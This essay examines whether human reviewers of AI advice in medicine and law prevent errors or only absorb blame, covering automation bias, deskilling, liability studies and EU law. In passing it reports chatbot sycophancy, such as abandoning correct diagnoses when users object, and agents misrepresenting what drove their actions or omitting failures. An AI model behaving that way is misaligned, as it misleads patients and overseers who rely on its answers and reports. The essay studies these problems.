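If the acne app wrote 500 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample would give a physician 50 to review. Reviewing 300 would take six months. By then the app would have issued 3,000 prescriptions, about 30 of them with the error, and the physician would have seen around three of those. A company can use sampling to discover a problem, but sampling doesn't protect most of the patients who have already been affected. It also often misses rare errors. If one prescription in 1,000 is dangerous, a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including one.

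Reviewing fewer cases leaves more time for each. A physician with ten hours a month could spend 72 seconds on each of 500 prescriptions or 12 minutes on each of 50. With 12 minutes, the physician is more likely to open the patient's record, and so more likely to catch an error that isn't obvious from the prescription alone.

Besides a random sample, Nolla's physicians will review every case with a side effect or an escalation, which should catch more of the harmful errors. That rule may miss sycophantic errors, because a patient who talks an app into the treatment they wanted has little reason to complain. For a conversational product, it would make sense to review extra cases in which the model changed its answer after the user objected. A company could also insert cases with known errors into the reviewers' queue, as airports do with baggage screeners, to find out how many the reviewers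 catch.

### When the model is better than its reviewer

All these designs assume that the reviewer can improve on the AI's answer. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, gave an early reason to doubt this. In that trial, access to an LLM barely changed doctors' scores, even though the LLM working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who used conventional resources (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).

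That trial ran in late 2023, and Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring system about a year later. Their doctors gained 7 to 10 points from AI. A better model doesn't explain the change, because the AI alone had a median score of 92% in the first trial and 89.5% in the second. Everett and colleagues credit how their system structured the work. Familiarity may also have helped, since the share of doctors who had never used generative AI fell from 32% to 8%. Even so, the doctors with AI did not outperform the AI alone.

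A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which combined 106 experiments on people working with AI, supports the same conclusion. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that working together improved results when people were better than the AI at a task, but adding a person made results worse when the AI was better. The combinations still tended to outperform people working alone. A hospital that compares doctors with AI to doctors without it may therefore see an improvement but miss that the AI alone would have done better.

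The CORA experiment shows how this happens. CORA was right 87.5% of the time, but physicians who saw its answers were right only 82.6% of the time. They ended up with the right answer in about 34% of decisions when CORA was wrong, and with a wrong answer in about 10% when it was right. Call these two shares *c* and *h*, and let *e* be the share of the model's answers that are wrong. A person with the final say improves on the model only if:

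*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *h*

With the CORA figures, the model has to be wrong more than about 24% of the time. The next table applies the same two shares to models of different quality.

| Model's errors in 1,000 answers | Errors the physicians correct | Right answers they change or reject | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 135 | 62 | 327 |
| 125 (CORA) | 42 | 91 | 174 |
| 50 | 17 | 99 | 132 |

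In every row, the physicians correct the same share of wrong answers and spoil the same share of right ones by changing them to wrong ones. They reduce the weakest model's errors but more than double the best model's, because a better model gives them fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil. At an error rate of 5%, they would have to spoil fewer than 2% of right answers to reduce errors overall. The calculation treats every error as equally serious and assumes that physicians' behavior stays the same as models improve. Real physicians might trust a better model more and spoil fewer of its right answers, but they would then also correct fewer of its errors.

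In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in *JAMA* that medicine is heading for this situation. According to Medical Economics, they expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical workflows, and perhaps many, by 2030. They blame deskilling and algorithm aversion, the tendency to override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About three-quarters of studies have found this aversion, which is strongest among highly trained experts. Doctors can show both algorithm aversion and automation bias, accepting some of a model's errors while rejecting some of its best advice.

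The essay's evidence varies in quality. In one study it cites, a Microsoft system diagnosed difficult cases correctly about four times as often as physicians did, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. More convincing evidence comes from a randomised trial in which people with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Adjusting a dose towards a measurable target is a much narrower task than general practice, so the trial doesn't show that AI can run a clinic.

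Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, and that physicians still match or beat AI in a few recent studies. Two of the four authors have a commercial interest. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians take the opposite view, that AI should support doctors' judgement, not replace it.

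### What the reviewer knows and the model doesn't

The case for removing the reviewer is strongest when the doctor and the model have the same information, but they often don't. A pharmacist might know that the man with the leftover amoxicillin had a severe reaction to penicillin as a child, which makes amoxicillin dangerous for him. If the man doesn't mention the reaction to the chatbot, it can reason correctly from what he typed and still suggest something that could kill him.

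A better model can still make errors when it lacks information. If a decisive fact is missing from the record in 3% of cases, even a flawless reasoner may get those cases wrong. A reviewer who overrides the model only when they know such a fact would correct errors that the model can't, while changing few of its right answers. Hospitals could encourage this by asking reviewers "What do you know about this patient that isn't in the record?" instead of "Do you agree?" The first question is also harder to answer without thinking.

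Everett and colleagues cite a study in which AI performed well on large-scale medical image analysis, while people remained better at unusual cases that required context or experience. They also cite Wilder and colleagues, who trained a model for detecting breast cancer in lymph nodes to concentrate on the cases that pathologists found hardest, and to learn when to defer to them. This approach assigns each case to whichever of the two, person or model, handles it better, so it needs updating as either changes.

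The advantage could also shrink. Once someone enters the penicillin reaction in the record, the model can use it too. Models may even become better at finding such facts. In a study that Emanuel and his co-authors cite, physicians judged 159 simulated consultations and rated history-taking favourably in 85% of cases for Google's AMIE system, compared with 50% for human physicians. But asking good questions doesn't help if the answer requires touching a swollen abdomen or noticing that a patient is afraid of her husband. Human reviewers will probably remain useful longer for that kind of work than for checking a diagnosis from a written summary.

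### Do reviewers keep their skills?

A reviewer also needs enough skill to recognise an error, and relying on AI may erode that skill. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards.

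A fall of six percentage points is large for people who had each performed thousands of these procedures. But the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. Spotting a growth on a screen also differs from judging a chatbot's argument, so the study doesn't show how quickly a lawyer or family doctor would lose the ability to check a chatbot's advice.

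Mitchell and colleagues trace the underlying problem to an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to take over when it fails. Staged oversight could produce the same result. A dermatologist who once treated acne every day and now reviews a few dozen AI prescriptions a month will have fewer recent cases of their own to judge them by.

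Emanuel and his co-authors treat deskilling as one reason why human oversight will make AI worse. Deskilling could equally be a reason to make professionals practise. Pathologists could regularly read some slides without AI, for example, and the results would also show whether their skills were holding up. Doctors also get practice when they record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, because they still have to work through the case. This practice takes time, and is worthwhile only where someone would need the skill, either because the AI sometimes fails in ways a person can detect or because the service has to continue when the AI is unavailable.

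### Reviewing agents that act quickly

AI agents make reviewing harder because they carry out tasks in many steps, often faster than a person can follow. A chatbot might tell a small business owner how to claim a tax deduction, while an agent could search her accounts, choose the deductions, fill in the return and ask for permission to file it. A mistake in that return might come from a receipt the agent misread forty steps earlier.

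Mitchell and colleagues say that when users are asked for permission too often, they stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem called "approval fatigue". Experienced software developers who oversee coding agents also take shortcuts. They treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. An agent's own account may not help, because it can misrepresent what drove its actions or leave out failures. Their position paper draws on other people's research and developers' reports, much of it about programming, and doesn't measure how many errors tired reviewers miss.

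If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day, a reviewer who spends three minutes on each request needs ten hours. At five seconds each, the reviews take about 17 minutes, but hardly anyone could do them properly. A person can review such an agent only if the developer cuts the number of decisions, for instance by letting the agent read and draft freely but requiring approval before it sends money, files a form or deletes anything.

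Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important points and displays that help users catch up with what the agent has done. They also want employers to rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise fatigue and keep their skills in use. These measures reduce the speed that makes agents attractive, so a business under pressure will be tempted to drop them.

Poor review can also affect later models. Mitchell and colleagues warn that developers may train agents on feedback from the people who oversee them. If the business owner approves a doubtful deduction because it is the fiftieth request that morning, and her approval becomes training data, the next version of the agent will be more likely to claim similar deductions.

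## When does a human in the loop only move the blame?

A human in the loop merely shifts the blame when the reviewer has to answer for errors but has no realistic chance of preventing them. A doctor who must sign an AI recommendation every few seconds is in that position. A lawyer who cites invented cases usually isn't, because looking them up takes minutes. Many uses of chatbots fall between these two.

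### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies the term to people who take the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. Blaming the nearest operator protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots without its usual protections. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled and its wings lost lift. Pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down, but the cockpit's design made the mistake harder to recognise. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls. When the nose rose too far, the computer treated the reading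 as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the correct response, but it made the reading valid again and restarted the warning. The plane hit the sea 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

French investigators described several causes, including the plane's feedback to the pilots and the crew's training, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor, but not yet on this plane. Elish adds that certification rules treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, the autopilot had worked correctly and only the pilots could have failed.

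Elish was writing about public blame, not legal liability, and a court has since reached a very different conclusion. Airbus and Air France blamed pilot error, according to Daily Sabah's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash*, and a lower court acquitted them in 2023. DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both of corporate manslaughter in May 2026 and held them "solely and entirely responsible". It fined each company €225,000, the maximum, and both said they would appeal. Courts can move blame from the pilots back to the companies, but this conviction came 17 years after the crash.

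Elish's argument applies only when three conditions hold: several people or organisations share control of the system; the operator lacks the information, time or authority to prevent the failure; and others hold the operator responsible anyway. Chatbot use often meets the first condition, since a developer trains the model, a hospital decides how many cases a doctor must review, and the doctor signs off. It meets the second much less consistently, because a doctor reading a chatbot's advice can usually open the patient's record or call a colleague, which the pilots of a falling plane could not do. Cigna's reviewers fit Elish's description better, if managers set their pace as one former medical director alleged.

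The third condition can fail too. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its display showed that no dose had been delivered, so technicians could not have known about the fault, and the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. A chatbot's error can seldom be traced to such a clear defect.

Sycophancy makes the defect even harder to see. Suppose the doctor who suspects pneumonia in the breathless woman types in his own list of diagnoses, the chatbot agrees, and she dies of a blood clot that neither mentioned. The transcript will show that he suggested pneumonia and the chatbot agreed. He made the first mistake and deserves some of the blame, but an investigator would have to rerun the case without his list to find the chatbot's share.

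### When a rule requires a reviewer

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes a similar argument about regulation. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Some restrict fully automated decisions, others require officials to keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining "meaningful" precisely.

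His argument has three premises:

1. People can't reliably do the checking that these policies expect of them.
2. The promise of a human check makes officials and the public more willing to accept a system that they would otherwise reject or insist on fixing.
3. When the system fails, its buyers and sellers can point to the person who was supposed to catch the error.

Green finds all of this in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the detective had not chosen to buy it. In a milder example, Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, then called it only a "second opinion" when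 critics objected.

Courts can reason in the same way. In State v. Loomis, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because the score is useless if it can't change any sentence, and if it can, defendants need a stronger safeguard than a reminder that the judge is free to ignore it.

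The first premise is too strong for chatbots, because doctors do catch some of the errors in an AI's advice, though too few. Green himself cites a study in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and he accepts that better design could help. The second premise fits an insurer or a hospital, where a promise of human review may determine whether a regulator or a board allows the software. It fits people at home less well, because nobody has to approve their use of a chatbot. The third premise applies in both settings. A company that sells a symptom checker can point to its reviewing clinician, and a chatbot's maker can point to its terms of use, where it told the user to see a clinician.

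Green would keep humans in the loop, but he would require an agency to publish evidence that people can oversee a particular algorithm effectively, and to win public approval, before using it in high-stakes decisions. He also argues that some uses, such as police surveillance, would be unacceptable even with perfect reviewers. That objection has little bearing on an acne app, but the demand for evidence is easy to apply here. A hospital would have to show how its doctors perform with a chatbot, including when the chatbot is wrong, instead of citing the chatbot's own exam score.

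### Who answers for an error now?

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. Whether the doctor breached that duty depends on what a reasonably careful doctor would have done. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that in the US a jury usually decides this after hearing experts from both sides, while German courts rely heavily on experts they appoint themselves. Consulting a chatbot doesn't transfer the doctor's duty to the company that made it. Lawyers owe duties to their clients and to the court, and judges don't accept AI as an excuse when they sanction lawyers for fabricated citations.

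Claims against a chatbot's developer are harder. The legal ethics lawyer Anthony Davis told Bloomberg Government that a malpractice claim needs "some kind of a contract" in which the other side agrees to give legal advice, and OpenAI's terms suggest it makes no such agreement. Another lawyer, Oliver Roberts, wasn't sure the terms would work as a defence, but thought OpenAI might be able to countersue a user who broke them. Both were discussing the 2025 wording. Under the current policy, a countersuit against someone who asked about her own case looks less plausible.

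Another possible claim is that a chatbot practises law without a licence. States define legal practice differently, and often vaguely. In 2014 South Carolina's Supreme Court cleared LegalZoom, a website that fills in legal forms from customers' answers. A chatbot that encourages a tenant to withhold her rent does much more than fill in a form, but that alone doesn't settle whether a court would say it was practising law.

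A product liability claim doesn't require a professional relationship, because it alleges that the product itself was defective. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let such claims proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide, insofar as they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas or expressions in it. That distinction is difficult to apply to sycophancy, because a tendency to agree with users looks like a design defect but is expressed in the chatbot's words.

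### Jurors are hardest on doctors who overrule the AI

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave US adults a case about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI tool recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as high. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added members of the German public and German doctors, who resemble the experts that advise German courts.

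| Average rating (higher means less blame) | Accepted standard advice | Rejected standard advice | Accepted unusual advice | Rejected unusual advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |

(The 6.07 appears in the paper as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

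All four groups judged the doctor most harshly for rejecting standard advice. When the advice was unusual, accepting or rejecting it made little difference. Among Americans, the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023, though differences between the two samples could explain part of the change. Both studies used a single written case about a dosing tool, with no lawyers or jury deliberation.

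A doctor who wrongly rejected the AI's advice made the mistake alone, while one who wrongly accepted it made the same mistake as the AI. If a sycophantic chatbot readily endorses a conventional treatment that the doctor already prefers, the record will show that the doctor followed standard care with the AI's support. A tool that objected would protect the patient better, but it would leave worse evidence against the doctor if he overruled it and was wrong. So a doctor worried about lawsuits has some reason to prefer the tool that agrees. Neither experiment tested this directly.

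Research on radiologists supports this. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a mock case in which a radiologist missed a patient's brain bleed. Participants were less likely to side with the radiologist when the AI had found the bleed. When the AI had also missed it, half sided with the patient. That fell to a third when participants were told the AI's false omission rate, the share of its "all clear" results that are wrong. Jurors seem to blame a doctor less when they know how often the AI is wrong.

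A follow-up study in *Nature Health* tested whether the order in which a radiologist and an AI worked affected how mock jurors judged the radiologist. In the case they considered, the AI flagged a scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleed. The patient, who had a suspected stroke, was treated with a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of the 282 mock jurors found a breach of duty when the radiologist read the scan only after the AI's warning, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand.

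The patient suffered the same injury in both versions, so the extra reading reduced the blame without helping her. An extra reading may well help real patients, but a hospital could also adopt it as a formality. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, described the wider pressure to agree with AI: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He expects patients to undergo unnecessary scans and follow-up tests as a result.

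### What European law asks of the reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The system must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

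These requirements are better than only requiring a signature, but the mistakes of the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggest that awareness of automation bias offers little protection. The Act also doesn't set a minimum review time per case or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. It is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. In most of those cases, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

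Article 14 doesn't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, which can include medical devices. Even then, Article 14 won't cover many chatbot conversations. A general chatbot that answers a question about a cold is not automatically a high-risk system, and the Act's category for the justice system covers tools for courts, not a solicitor's AI research assistant.

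The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies sooner, to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

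Two of its rules limit a manufacturer's ability to shift blame. A manufacturer can't use contract terms to exclude its liability to the injured person, and that liability doesn't shrink when someone else, such as a careless reviewer, contributed to the damage. If a defective medical chatbot and an inattentive doctor together injure a patient, the developer can't reduce the patient's compensation by blaming the doctor, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the doctor.

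The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it won't help someone who lost her savings or a legal claim through bad advice.

Even in medicine, its reach is uncertain, because it counts software as a product but doesn't count information as one. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though its column mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer might argue that a chatbot's answers are also just information. The patient could reply that a chatbot, unlike a newspaper, generates advice in response to her symptoms, and that the defect is in the software, which abandons correct answers when users push back. Courts have not yet settled this question.

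### Would anything change without the reviewer?

A reviewer provides real oversight, rather than just a signature, if removing them would change outcomes. Job titles and written policies can't show whether it would.

Two invented clinics, Elm Street and Harbour, use the same AI to draft replies to patients' questions about symptoms and medicines. Both have a policy that a licensed clinician reviews every recommendation before the patient receives it. Each handles 1,000 recommendations a month, of which 60 are wrong. Elm Street allows its clinicians 20 seconds per case, while Harbour requires them to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. To test their reviewers, both clinics also add 40 known errors to the queue and remove them before they can reach a patient.

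| | Elm Street | Harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 20 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Patient's record | In another program, slow to open | Open beside the question |
| A clinician who refuses to approve | Has to explain falling behind | Passes the case to a colleague, without penalty |
| Planted errors caught | 4 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 6 of 60 | 36 of 60 |
| Right recommendations changed to wrong ones | 9 of 940 | 19 of 940 |
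| Wrong recommendations sent to patients | 63 | 43 |

Without a reviewer, 60 wrong recommendations would go out. Elm Street's review therefore achieves nothing measurable, yet its clinicians' names are on all 63 errors. Harbour's review prevents 17 errors a month and takes 50 hours of clinicians' time, or about three hours per error prevented. That would be well worth the time for blood thinners, but probably not for acne cream.

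A real clinic wouldn't know the exact number of wrong recommendations, but it could estimate it by having doctors assess a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer or the reviewer's decision. Planted errors take less work and give a clear enough answer here. With 40 planted errors, the 95% range for the true catch rate is about 4% to 23% at Elm Street and 45% to 74% at Harbour. A clinic should also check how serious the corrected errors were. If Elm Street's six corrections were all of potentially fatal errors, its review would be worth keeping.

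A clinic has to record correct and mistaken overrides separately, because the total number doesn't show whether reviewers are improving decisions. If an AI is right 94% of the time, a good reviewer should agree with it nearly that often. Yet Green notes that some European guidance treats a decision as fully automated if the human agrees too often. Elm Street could tell its clinicians to change 55 recommendations a month, the same number as Harbour's, and only make its results worse.

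### Does the threat of a lawsuit make people check?

The best argument for holding reviewers liable is that somebody has to be liable. A doctor who could lose a licence has a reason to open the file. An injured patient needs an identifiable, preferably insured, person to sue, and a software company's terms may leave her with nobody else. Hospitals and insurers that pay for mistakes will also demand better tools and drop bad ones. Elish's critique allows for much of this. She accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since a machine can't answer to society in the same way.

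A simple calculation shows where this should work. A self-interested professional will check if the check costs less than the penalty it is likely to avoid:

cost of checking < chance of an error × chance that someone discovers it × penalty

Liability adds the least pressure to check a chatbot's work where sycophantic errors are most likely. Suppose checking a brief's citations costs a lawyer $150 of time, 5% of unchecked briefs contain a fake case, opponents find 80% of those, and the penalty averages $5,000. The expected penalty for not checking is $200, which is more than the cost of checking. Now suppose the error is a flattering legal theory built on real cases, and the chance that anyone traces the loss to the lawyer's use of a chatbot is 2%. If the other figures stay the same, the expected penalty falls to $5, while a proper check takes much longer than looking up citations. Many professionals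 would still check because they care about their clients.

The court records show that the threat of punishment didn't stop hundreds of lawyers from filing fabricated citations, an error that takes minutes to find. They don't show that sanctions had no deterrent effect, though they are often cited that way because cases multiplied despite fines and public embarrassment. Lawyers' use of AI also grew, and nobody knows whether the rate per filing rose or fell. There might have been many more cases without the sanctions, and the fall in new cases during 2026 fits deterrence as well as it fits better software.

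Deterrence also doesn't give clinicians more time. A clinician at Elm Street who fears a lawsuit can refuse to work at that pace, leave, or sign and hope the AI is right. Her fear will improve the review only if it leads her managers to slow the pace. The mock-juror studies cast further doubt on deterrence, because they suggest that the safest choice for a doctor worried about liability is often to go along with the AI, whether or not it is right.

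### Matching liability to control

Alternatively, each party could answer for what it controls. The developer would answer for how readily the model gives in to users and whatever it disclosed about that tendency. The clinic would answer for the pace of review, the access to records and the decision to use the tool. The clinician would answer for what a careful person could have done in the time available. Green similarly proposes moving accountability from frontline staff to the leaders who choose the system.

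Some judges already make allowances of this kind. The Delaware magistrate judge who fined two lawyers over AI-invented authorities spared the local counsel who had received the brief late. That was fair to him, but excusing lateness gives lawyers less reason to refuse a late brief. A control-based rule should therefore depend on whether the reviewer could safely have refused. A law firm partner usually can, while a junior doctor with a quota may not be able to.

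The other difficulty is proof, because patients can't see how a clinic sets its quotas or how a developer tested its model, and each defendant will blame the others. The European directive partly solves this by letting the injured person claim in full from the maker of a defective product and leaving the companies and professionals to divide the bill afterwards. A similar approach for clinics would let a patient recover from the clinic first. The clinician's share of responsibility would then depend on the clinic's own records of review times and planted errors.

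For sycophancy, who has control depends heavily on who could have known about the problem. A developer can run thousands of cases with and without a doctor's mistaken opinion and measure how often the model drops the right diagnosis, but a doctor who sees one answer at a time can't. If the developer publishes that rate and the doctor still pastes in his own diagnosis before asking for an independent view, most of the fault is the doctor's. If the developer knows the rate but doesn't publish it, the doctor has no practical way to tell when the second opinion he is relying on repeats his own.
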